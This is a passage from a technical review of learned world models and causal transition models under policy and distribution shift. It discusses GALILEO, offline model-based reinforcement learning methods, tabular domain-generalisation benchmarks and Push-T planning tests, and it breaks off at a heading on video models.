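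When the recorded state is complete, the same model is correct whatever these weights are, and the weights affect only how much a wrong rule's errors on unusual pushes count against it in a finite log.

Weighting can give unusual actions more influence, but it can't add actions that the log lacks. If the controller's noise never exceeds 0.05, the log contains no push that is 1 too hard. Weighting also depends on a good estimate of the propensity. Chen and colleagues tested it on real cancer patients' genetic profiles with simulated treatments, and their Gaussian propensity model didn't match the distribution of those treatments. In one task with only mild bias, weighting raised the error from 0.38 to 6.57.

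Sequential problems add a further complication, because a new policy changes which states the system visits as well as which actions it takes there. The correct weight for a target policy β is then

w(s, a) = [d_β(s) · β(a | s)] / [d_μ(s) · μ(a | s)],

where d is how often each policy visits a state. *Learning from Random Demonstrations*, a 2024 paper on offline learning, applies this idea to a world model by *Learning from Random Demonstrations* (2024)'s own schedule of repeated updates: as the learned policy moves away from the behaviour policy, the program re-estimates the weights and retrains the model. That suits a program that improves one policy at a time. A planner may try thousands, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

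### Training against the worst policy

Chen and colleagues therefore replace the single target policy with an adversary. Their objective is

min over models M, max over policies β: average over the log of w(s, a) · loss(s, a, s').

The adversary searches for the policy whose states and actions the model predicts worst, and the model then trains on that distribution. In an idealised version of the ball experiment, the researchers generated real data from many controllers, each aiming at a different line, and repeatedly trained the model on whichever dataset it predicted worst. The resulting model had small errors for all the controllers, whereas a model trained the ordinary way had small errors only for those that aimed near y = 62.5.

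With only one log, this version is impossible. The practical algorithm, GALILEO, approximates the adversary in four steps:

1. It trains a policy μ̂ to imitate the behaviour policy.
2. It lets μ̂ act inside the current model, which produces an artificial log.
3. It trains two classifiers, or discriminators, to tell real records from artificial ones. D₀ receives the whole transition (s, a, s') and D₁ only the state and action.
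4. It updates the model and returns to step 2.

The update uses the score

A(s, a, s') = log D₀(s, a, s') − log D₁(s, a),

which is high when the next state looks realistic, after allowing for how realistic the state and action already looked. The model maximises

E_artificial[A · log M(s' | s, a)] + E_real[(H − A) · log M(s' | s, a)],

where H measures how random the real system is at that state and action. The first term rewards the model for producing transitions that pass as real. The second makes it fit real records more closely where its own output is easy to spot.

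This version drops the adversarial policies and uses only an imitation of the original policy, so GALILEO is never trained on the true result of an unusual push. Its advantage over ordinary training probably comes from noise that Chen and colleagues add to the imitated policy. Under the rule y' = 62.5 − 14a, an extra push of 0.1 moves the ball 1.4 units in the wrong direction, and over several steps such jumps produce trajectories that a classifier can recognise as artificial. In their ablation tests, GALILEO's error rose when they removed the noise or scored each step separately, which fits this explanation.

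If that is how it works, GALILEO favors models in which small departures from the policy's usual actions have unremarkable results. This is reasonable for a ball, but it could mislead in a system where a small departure has a drastic effect. The preference also gives little reason to reject the rule that ignores the push, so the few unusual pushes in the log are still needed to help reject it.

### Results in simulation

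Chen and colleagues varied the amount of noise in a task with the same structure as the ball example. With probability p, the controller adds noise drawn uniformly from −e to e, and otherwise it adds none. The rule that ignores position has an extra mean squared error of 75pe² on the logged data, which must be detected against random motion with a variance of about 2. The last three columns give each method's error over the whole range of actions, averaged over three runs.

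| Noise range (e) | Share of actions with noise (p) | Extra error of the wrong rule on the log | Ordinary training | Propensity weighting | GALILEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.19 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.04 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 | 37.5 | 32.0 | 6.2 |

Ordinary training fails once the wrong rule adds much less error than the ball's own randomness. In the worst cases, the trained model predicts that harder pushes send the ball lower, when they actually send it higher. Weighting also fails, at a somewhat lower noise level. Even in the third row, weighting's error on the worst action for each state was 22.7, against 4.1 for GALILEO.

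GALILEO's advantage was smaller on MuJoCo's simulated robots. Chen and colleagues trained on logs from one mediocre policy per robot and tested on logs from an expert and from a mixture of policies. GALILEO's error on the test logs was 17 to 37 per cent lower than that of a model trained the ordinary way. It was still 2 to 11 times GALILEO's error on the training log, so most of the added error from the policy shift remained.

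They also used the model to rank ten unseen policies per robot, a task called off-policy evaluation. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated order matches the true order and about 0 for a random order. GALILEO averaged 0.44. The next-best method, VPM, averaged 0.29, and the best method from the DICE family, which estimates density ratios like w above, averaged 0.15. The other methods' averages leave out HalfCheetah, the simulated running cheetah, because no scores were available for it. On the remaining two robots, GALILEO averaged 0.51.

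None of the competing methods in this comparison was an ordinary learned transition model, so the result supports using a model to evaluate policies but doesn't show how much the adversarial training contributed. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also takes a model-based approach. It proposes to evaluate language-model agents by simulating their behaviour in a learned world model, which avoids estimating density ratios.

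Another comparison did include ordinary training. It used each model to train a new policy, with no safeguards to stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors. Over the standard 1,000 steps, the errors compounded so badly that every model failed. Chen and colleagues then shortened the task to 10, 20 and 40 steps. On a scale where 100 is the score of a policy trained in the real simulator, policies trained in GALILEO's model averaged 51, compared with 21 for ordinary training and 20 for weighting.

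All of the methods failed on HalfCheetah, with the cheetahs standing still or running backwards. At 40 steps, the policy trained in GALILEO's model had a return of −14, slightly worse than the −13 from ordinary training, while a policy trained in the real simulator reached 49. Yet GALILEO's prediction error on the expert's HalfCheetah log was 31 per cent lower than that of ordinary training, so even a sizeable gain in accuracy can fail to improve the policy.

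### The food-delivery trial

Chen and colleagues also tested GALILEO on a large food-delivery platform. Couriers choose which orders to accept, and at busy times there may be too few couriers. The platform therefore pays them an allowance on top of the normal fee. The allowance varies by hour within a fixed daily budget. Human experts set the allowances and raised them when couriers were scarce.

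This problem has the same structure as the ball example, with the allowance in place of force. High allowances coincide with low supply in the logged data, and a conventionally trained model predicted that raising the allowance would reduce the number of orders that couriers accept. A planner that used this model would cancel every allowance. The conventionally trained models got the direction of the effect wrong in almost all of the six cities studied, while GALILEO predicted in all six that supply rises with the allowance.

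Nobody knows the true response curves, so this check relies on the common-sense assumption that more pay doesn't discourage couriers. For firmer evidence, the researchers ran a randomised trial of allowances in one city. They sorted the trial records by the effect each model predicted and checked whether the largest real effects came first. GALILEO's order was better than random, but the ordinary model's was not. This is the most direct test of GALILEO's causal predictions, though it covers one city and checks only the order of the predicted effects, not their size.

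Finally, they deployed a policy. A planner used GALILEO's model to choose allowances, and the researchers split each city at random into two parts, one with the new policy and one where the experts' policy continued. The outcome was the share of orders that a courier accepted within five minutes. They measured it for 10 days before the change and 14 days after, and compared how much it had changed in each part:

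gain = average over 14 days of [(new policy − its baseline) − (experts' policy − its baseline)].

The gains were 1.63, 0.79, 0.41, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.14 percentage points. The smallest gain means that 14 more of every 10,000 orders were accepted within five minutes. The published figures have no margins of error, but all six are positive. If the two policies were equally good and the cities independent, six positive results would occur by chance one time in 64.

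An A/B test like this compares two policies, so it is good evidence that the new allowances worked better than the experts' own, but weaker evidence about the model. A planner can beat a human policy with a model that gets the size of every effect wrong, as long as the model roughly identifies the hours when extra money helps most. The trial also had no group whose allowances came from an ordinary or a reweighted model, and a simple model that forced supply to rise with the allowance might have done just as well.

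Dividing each city may have exaggerated the gains. If couriers crossed into the area with better-timed allowances, they would have raised supply there and lowered it in the comparison area, and the formula counts both changes as improvement.

The experts may also have acted on things the log doesn't record, such as a local event. These would be hidden confounders, which neither weighting nor GALILEO can correct for. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) addresses that case by using recorded variables as proxies for the missing context.

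### Causal graphs on offline data

Zhu and colleagues developed FOCUS alongside their error bounds. The algorithm learns a graph from a fixed log by testing whether each current variable and each next-step variable are independent given the other current variables. It doesn't condition on the other next-step variables, because conditioning on a shared effect can make unrelated causes look connected. The learned graphs were 99.3 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent when the test conditioned on all the other variables and to 62 per cent when it assumed linear relations.

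The program then uses the graph as a mask inside MOPO, a dense method for learning policies offline, so the comparison with plain MOPO isolates the effect of the graph. In one task, a toy car has to drive to a destination. If the car always travels at the same speed, its velocity along one axis almost determines its velocity along the other, so each velocity becomes a spurious input for predicting position along the other axis. The table shows average returns and standard deviations.

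| Source of the log | Toy car, FOCUS | Toy car, MOPO | Pendulum, FOCUS | Pendulum, MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policies | 68 ± 21 | −30 ± 50 | 24 ± 18 | 9 ± 6 |
| One fixed policy | −59 ± 41 | −50 ± 34 | 25 ± 14 | 2.5 ± 0.1 |
| Many policies, saved during training | 86 ± 18 | 46 ± 28 | 49 ± 19 | 43 ± 8 |

The graph helped in most cases, but both methods failed on the toy car data gathered by a fixed policy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extremely biased data can make even a causal model fail, which is consistent with the ball example. The graph did help on the pendulum data gathered by a fixed policy, but the pendulum was the only MuJoCo task they reported, because in most of the others the true graph is nearly complete and FOCUS reduces to MOPO.

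When varied records were added to the fixed-policy log in increasing amounts, FOCUS performed well after a small addition, while MOPO needed a large one. A causal graph can therefore reduce the amount of varied data a model needs, even if it can't replace that data entirely.

*BECAUSE* compresses states and actions into features, learns a graph of the links between them as a sparse matrix, and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the log has little data. The tests covered 18 tasks, nine under the same conditions as the log and nine under changed conditions. In one of the changed tasks, a robot had to lift a cube whose colour was correlated with its position in training but not in the test. This is the same kind of problem as the wiper one, and a mask is well suited to it.

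The full method succeeded in 73.3 per cent of attempts under familiar conditions and 43.0 per cent under changed ones. Without the learned links, these rates fell to 57.9 and 33.2 per cent. With the links but with optimistic planning instead of the penalty, they were 64.4 and 32.4 per cent. Under changed conditions, replacing the penalty therefore reduced success about as much as removing the links did. The method assumes that the graph of links stays the same between training and testing.

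### Avoiding unfamiliar actions

Most offline methods leave the model uncorrected and keep the policy away from places where it may be wrong. They need to, because a policy trained inside a flawed model tends to find and use the flaws, a problem that the survey *World Models* (2026) calls model exploitation. MOPO trains several transition models on the same log and replaces the reward r with

r − c · u(s, a),

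where u measures the models' uncertainty and c sets the strength of the penalty. A similar method, MOReL, sends the simulated agent to a low-reward final state whenever the models disagree too much.

In the ball example, suppose three models have learned the three rules in the table. Their predictions match for the usual push and differ by up to 15 units for the harder one, so the penalty steers the policy back towards the usual push. This protects against disaster, but the harder push is never tested, even if it would have been better.

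The protection also depends on the models making different mistakes. In the fourth row of the noise table, ordinary training had an error of 33.5 with a standard deviation of only 1.3 across runs, and its responses were in the wrong direction. If every model in the ensemble learned the same wrong rule, their predictions would agree and the penalty would stay small.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses an adversary, but for the opposite purpose from GALILEO. It adapts the model during training to minimise the policy's return, so the policy learns to do well even if the model is unfavourable. This makes the policy robust without making the model more accurate.

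Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that pessimism is often the wrong response. Their example is a slot machine with two arms, where the log covers only one arm, and that arm pays out half the time. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty always pulls the familiar arm, however good the other one is. They instead train a policy with memory across many plausible models. When deployed, this policy tries the unknown arm briefly, then keeps whichever arm turns out better. It loses a little reward if the unknown arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

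The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and ends each simulated run when uncertainty exceeds the highest level found in the logged data. Across 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running, its average score was 80.1, compared with 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for VIPO, the best pessimistic method. NEUBAY did worst on data with narrow coverage, where it was one of the best methods on only three of 15 medium-quality datasets.

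NEUBAY's results on logs from a single policy varied widely. It scored a record 106.4 on a walking robot's log but 54.2 on a hopping robot's, where adding a penalty raised the score to 105.8. Ni and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing some settings by testing policies in the real simulator. Someone with only a log couldn't run those tests, so they might not know whether NEUBAY would do well without the penalty or need it.

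Logs from several people give a model more variation to learn from, even if each person has fixed habits. *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Clark, Chung and colleagues, 2022) treats each demonstrator as an environment and adds the REx penalty on differences in loss between demonstrators. This resembles training against the worst policy, but uses real policies whose data is in the log. The penalty improved predictions for unseen demonstrators on all nine datasets, and on six of them the best policy came from a model trained with it. But better predictions for unseen demonstrators did not reliably come with better policies.

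*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares agents that gather their own data with agents that learn from another agent's log. An active agent tends to visit states where its model predicts a high reward, so it soon collects evidence against overly optimistic predictions and can correct its model. The offline agents couldn't make these corrections, and their models made larger errors when their own policies led them into states the log didn't cover.

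## Tests on prediction tasks with naturally occurring shifts

Prediction tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as those between New England and the rest of the United States or between one school and another, are a more neutral test of invariance than the simulator experiments, where the researchers chose the shifts. Most of these tasks don't involve dynamics, since the model predicts a fact about a person, such as whether they have diabetes. But they test the hypothesis behind causal transition models, that a predictor restricted to the causes of its target holds up better on data from a new place or institution.

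### Sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this hypothesis on 16 tasks with tabular data about health, work, education, social benefits and voting. Fourteen of the tasks come from the TableShift benchmark. In each task, models are trained on some environments and tested on another. For example, models that predict income are trained on data from every US region except New England and tested on data from New England.

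Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs into groups, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice:

- **Causal** inputs almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- **Arguably causal** inputs include all the causal ones, plus any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target also affects them.
- **Anti-causal** inputs are almost certainly effects of the target.

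For each set of inputs, they trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including tree ensembles, neural networks and specialised robustness methods, and tried 50 settings for each. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, as a real user would have to. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models, and checks on its robustness used another 468,000.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate, within the margins of error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal inputs did at least as well in every task as models that used only the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common answer.

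The causal models also did not lose less accuracy in the new environment. Models with all inputs lost significantly less accuracy than the strictly causal models in seven tasks. The strictly causal models lost significantly less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they gave the majority answer for nearly everyone. Models with all inputs and models with arguably causal inputs lost indistinguishable amounts of accuracy in 15 tasks. This second comparison is a fairer test of the causal hypothesis, because the strict selection leaves out many probable causes.

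### The diabetes task in numbers

The diabetes task has 1,444,176 records from a US health survey. Models train on white respondents and face respondents of other races in the test. They receive 25 inputs:

| Group | Number of inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal only | 13 | Body mass index, income, diet, exercise, current smoking |
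| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease |
| Other | 2 | State, survey year |

The best models for each set of inputs were roughly 87.2 to 87.8 per cent accurate on white respondents and roughly 82.5 to 83.5 per cent accurate on the others, a drop of about 4.2 to 5.0 percentage points. Models with all 25 inputs did best on both groups.

These differences are small, and most of the fall in accuracy probably reflects the higher rate of diabetes in the second population. A program that answers "no diabetes" for everybody loses 4.7 points between the two populations for that reason alone. The fall is therefore weak evidence about whether any relation between inputs and target stopped holding. The models were also poor at finding people with diabetes. On balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with the disease and people without it, the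 best models scored only about 55 per cent, and answering "no diabetes" for everybody scores 50.

The 25 inputs also omit the respondent's age, an obvious cause of diabetes. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a diagnosis of high blood pressure can be a proxy for age as well as an effect of diabetes. A model that drops the diagnosis loses both kinds of information.

The choice of inputs mattered more for income, where accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60 to 80 per cent. The strictly causal set for this task contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation count as arguably causal, because income can affect both.

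### Effects of the target and invariance methods

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. On their own, these inputs predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Some inputs with no obvious causal link also helped, such as the survey year, which carries information about the economy, and the hospital, which carries information about which patients go there.

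Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. No subset clearly beat the full set except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online tutoring program. Models for that task did better in new schools without the input that identifies the skill being tested. The skill is a cause of the result, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the finding. A likely reason is poor coverage, since a model can't learn how hard a skill is if its training schools rarely tested it. If so, this is a naturally occurring case of a true cause taking unfamiliar values, and a causal mask would have kept the harmful input.

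Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods. None of these five methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. ICP ran on six tasks and found causes in only one. This is unsurprising, since hidden confounders and changes in the target's own mechanism tend to make ICP return no causes.

General algorithms for discovering causal graphs did no better. Two of them selected high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although it is more plausibly an effect. A third, run on a sample of 1,000 records, selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

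### Earlier and later benchmarks

Research on images had produced a similar result four years earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for domain generalisation, which is the study of prediction in environments absent from the training data. DomainBed included seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model's settings. With careful tuning, ERM matched the state of the art across the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because the user has no data from the new environment to tune on.

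*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that DomainBed showed most earlier gains came from inconsistent testing. It also reports that even methods that excelled on synthetic shifts had large performance losses under the natural shifts in WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue samples. According to the paper, NICO++ added 200,000 images to cover a wider range of shifts, after measurements showed that the range in earlier datasets was narrow.

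*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol sets no rule for networks that start from pretrained weights. If the pretraining images resemble the test environment, that environment is no longer new to the network.

### Missing causes and stable proxies

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply to Nastl and Hardt. They looked at how much each input's relation to the target changed between environments in three of the tasks with the largest gaps. This relation changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and hardly changed for many of the non-causal ones. A model with every input could therefore rely on stable non-causal information that the causal model lacked.

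Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that the tables omitted confounders. The diabetes task leaves out age, which supports the second explanation. The effects may also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California, and that social scientists consider such variation normal. If effects vary this way, the mechanism has shifted, and no choice of inputs would make it invariant.

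To show when a causal predictor wins, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a list of non-causal inputs, and s is 1 in training. The model with all inputs won when s stayed at 1, and the model with x alone won when s became −1. The arithmetic shows how large the change has to be. Let the noise have variance 1, let V be the variance of b·r, and suppose that x and r are independent. With unlimited data, the mean squared errors are

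all inputs: 1 + (1 − s)²·V, and x alone: 1 + s²·V.

Using all inputs is better as long as s is above 1/2, so a non-causal relation must lose more than half its strength before dropping it improves prediction. This fits the earlier result that causal coefficients are best only in the worst case and predict less well than least squares under mild shifts. But r helps to generate y in this equation, so it looks more like a cause whose effect reverses than a spurious variable. The simulation shows the value of dropping unstable inputs, which needn't be the non-causal ones.

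They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for calling inputs causal without checking that they were stable. This criticism is weaker, because a user can check stability only across the training environments. ICP does this, and it found no usable inputs in five of six tasks.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models and found that those more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too. The pattern held across architectures, training times and amounts of training data, though it was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images.

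Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern is a warning sign. For example, several models trained on a log that doesn't record standing water might rely on a car's wipers to different degrees when predicting its deceleration. On rainy days, the models that rely on the wipers most will tend to be the most accurate. If drivers in the test use their wipers only to clear dust, those models should be the least accurate. If they are still the most accurate, the test hasn't made the wipers misleading enough for a model to score better by ignoring them. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift does expose reliance on spurious inputs, and find that most leading benchmarks don't meet them. The paper's conference version recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic,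 that break old correlations.

Average accuracy can hide harmful shifts within a benchmark. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples where this pattern reverses. They found coherent groups, some containing more than half of the test set. A search for reversals will find some by chance, but groups this large are hard to dismiss.

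However, the slope of the line depends on training as well as on the data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), adding wrong labels to the training set reversed the pattern in experiments with coloured digits and satellite images. With satellite images, the usual pattern held if training stopped before the model had memorised the wrong labels. The absence of a positive correlation therefore does not by itself show that a benchmark is sound. Benchmarks for spurious correlation also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods' scores on two popular benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated.

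These replies support the theory more than the methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test. When the correlation was extreme, ERM did worse than chance and domain-generalisation methods beat it, but those methods still did much worse than an ERM model trained without the added correlation. More varied training data may help more. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that several methods failed on coloured digits when the link between colour and label was reversed in the test. Adding another training environment with the original link didn't fix this, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one.

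Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues largely confirm this by identifying which assumptions failed. Whatever the reason, using every input is still the better choice for someone who has to predict income in a new region. The results are much weaker evidence about shifts that reverse a correlation, because these benchmarks seem to contain few of them. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods predict better, and point to early successes with photographs of wild animals.

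### From tables to dynamics

The finding about anti-causal inputs applies least directly to transition models, whose inputs all come before the target. It does apply to estimating a hidden current state, because sensor readings are effects of that state, just as high blood pressure is an effect of diabetes. A robot that ignored these readings could infer very little about the state.

Datasets differ in how many causes they leave unrecorded. A simulator can log the complete state, which removes the main reason non-causal inputs helped on the tabular datasets. A car without a sensor for standing water is closer to the diabetes survey, and the most accurate model will use wiper activity as a stand-in for the water until the relation between the two weakens considerably.

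Nastl and Hardt suggest that ordinary models succeed because the environments may be reweighted versions of each other, in which case the best classifier for one is the best for all. This holds when the weights depend only on the inputs, as they do in a policy shift with a complete state. Their evidence is therefore consistent with the theory that a dense model can cope with policy shift where its log has good coverage.

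A correct mask can still reduce the amount of data a model needs. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, tested this on 3,450 synthetic tasks without distribution shift. They gave models only the target's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, which together make every other input redundant. In a transition model with a complete state, this set is just the target's causes. The median error fell by 35 per cent for ridge regression and 24 per cent for a neural network, but by only 4 per cent for XGBoost, a tree method that already selects inputs.

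In ordinary linear regression, estimating p coefficients from n records adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the error, where σ² is the noise variance. With 1,000 records, cutting 200 inputs to the 20 that matter reduces the error by 23 per cent of the noise variance. With 100,000 records, the reduction is about 0.2 per cent.

When Wan and colleagues learned masks from data, the masks rarely did better than using every input. Leaving out a needed input did more harm than keeping a useless one, and the discovery algorithms tended to leave inputs out. With 200 inputs, one algorithm kept fewer than half of the inputs it should have. Learned causal transition models may have the same problem, since CDL also missed many true arrows in its robot simulation.

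The biggest difference is that a planner chooses some of its inputs. None of the 16 tasks involves predicting what would happen if someone changed a person's diet or occupation. Nastl and Hardt describe a medical case where such a prediction matters. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals to predict deaths from pneumonia, hoping to identify low-risk patients who could stay at home. Other researchers later pointed out that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which made their death rate lower than average. A model trained on these records would rate patients with asthma as safe to send home.

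Testing that model in a new hospital wouldn't reveal the danger if the new hospital also sent patients with asthma to intensive care, because the model's accuracy would be high in both places. Using a causal mask to restrict the model to causes of survival wouldn't help either, because asthma does affect survival and the mask would keep it. The model also needs the treatment as an input, and records of similar patients who received ordinary care. Domain-generalisation benchmarks don't measure whether a model has either.

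Nastl and Hardt's other medical example is an observation shift, in which models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. The models remained fairly accurate when researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt suggest this may count as evidence for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. But the gain came from choosing better variables, and a causal graph over the raw measurements might not have helped.

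Dynamics researchers have an advantage over survey researchers because they can create the environments they need. If they suspect that a model relies on the wipers, they can run the wipers on a dry road and measure the deceleration. Randomising the brake pressure in the same trial would also test the predictions that a planner uses.

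## Tests of large black-box world models under shift

A dense model is most likely to learn the true transition law when researchers can keep gathering data. If the learner's own program picks the actions, the model receives everything that program used to pick them, and the data cover the situations a planner will need predictions for, then ordinary training of a large enough network should approach the law without a causal graph. According to the theorems on robust agents, a network that can cope with enough shifts must also have learned the causal structure.

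### Collecting data with the current policy

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned a common engineering habit into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Fit a model to the data gathered so far and compute a good policy for that model.
2. Run the policy in the real system and record what happens, which exposes over-optimistic predictions.
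3. Add about as many records from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations.
4. Refit the model to all the data and repeat.

For a model trained on a single log from the exploration source, the learned policy π̂ can cost more than a rival policy π' by at most

ε_plan + ½ · (c(π̂) + c(π')) · H · ε.

Here ε_plan is the error from imperfect planning, ε is the model's average prediction error on the log, and H = γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of possible costs per step. The factor c(π) is the largest ratio between how often π visits a state and action and how often the exploration data contain them. A learned policy that spends a tenth of its time on a manoeuvre that fills a thousandth of the log has a c(π̂) of at least 100. With repeated collection, the bound becomes

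ε_plan + c(π') · H · (ε_model + ε_regret),

where ε_model is the lowest error that any model in the chosen class achieves on all the collected data, and ε_regret shrinks to zero over the rounds with a suitable learning rule. The term c(π̂) is gone because half the records come from the learned policies themselves.

The true law doesn't have to be in the model class, which suits neural networks. But the exploration data must still cover the states that good policies visit, and someone must be willing to run a half-trained policy on the real system. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and per-step costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900, while the total discounted costs of two policies can differ by at most 100. The average error must therefore be below about 0.01 for the bound to be informative, even when c(π') is 1.

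Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables, using linear models. Collecting data repeatedly produced a policy that could hover with any of three exploration sources, while training on a single log worked well with only one of them. The final policy also beat the expert controller. A variant that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then stalled.

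### Randomised physics and recent history

Repeated data collection deals with policy shift. The usual black-box remedy for mechanism shift is domain randomisation, in which a simulator draws masses, friction and other physical parameters at random for each training episode. A model that receives only the current state and action then learns the average response across those parameters. If a trolley weighs 1 kg in half the episodes and 2 kg in the rest, a push of 2 newtons accelerates it at 2 or 1 m/s², but the model predicts 1.5 m/s², which is wrong for both masses.

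Recent history fixes this. With ξ for the physical parameters and h for the last few states and actions, the correct prediction is

P(s' | s, a, h) = Σ_ξ P(s' | s, a, ξ) · P(ξ | s, a, h).

One earlier push reveals the trolley's mass, which can then inform later predictions. This is called context inference, and a network trained on many randomised episodes can learn it without doing the calculation. It resembles the joint belief over states and shifts in Ceriscioli and Mohan's causal POMDP, except that the network learns the range of shifts from its training episodes instead of being given a list.

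A 4 kg trolley is outside that range, and training doesn't determine what the network will predict for it. A model with the formula "force divided by mass" would need only the new mass. Randomisation can also bring back confounding if the policy that gathers the data receives the true mass and the model doesn't.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods, including domain randomisation, under 273 settings that altered observations, actions and dynamics, separately or together. The robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both groups performed much worse as the shifts grew. Methods didn't reliably do best under the kind of shift they were designed for. These scores measure how well policies perform, so they are only indirect evidence about transition models.

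### Planning when the scene looks different

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested learned world models on Push-T, the block-pushing task. Under familiar conditions, planners succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts with LeWM, 78 per cent with PLDM and 92 per cent with DINO-WM. A fourth model, TD-MPC2, normally alternates between training and gathering its own data, and it reached only 12 per cent when trained on the fixed expert log. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner proposed unfamiliar actions whose outcomes the model mispredicted, which is the failure Ross and Bagnell's first bound allows for.

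The researchers then changed one feature of the scene at a time. Success was lower in this test even with no change.

| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
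| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The rates for altered scenes are all multiples of 2, which suggests about 50 attempts each, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Colour does not affect how a block slides, so the first three changes shift only the observations and leave the transition law the same. LeWM's success still fell from 51 to 6 per cent when the background changed. The cause could be the encoder, which turns images into latent states, or the predictor, which then receives latent states unlike any it trained on. Changes of size and shape also alter how the agent and block make contact, so they shift both the observations and the dynamics. Giving the predictor the true state, as Nam and colleagues did with their variants of the same task, would help to separate the two.

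A causal mask couldn't easily remove the background colour, because an encoder may spread colour and block position across the same latent numbers.

Maes and colleagues also checked whether prediction error explains failed plans. They ran 256 trajectories at each of four levels of shift, from expert training data to random behaviour in scenes with every feature altered. Error rose with the shift, but at each level the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs matter more than the size of the error. Another explanation is that planning depends on how the model ranks the plans. An error that changes every plan's score equally leaves the ranking intact, but even a small error can make a bad plan look best.

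### Physical laws in video models

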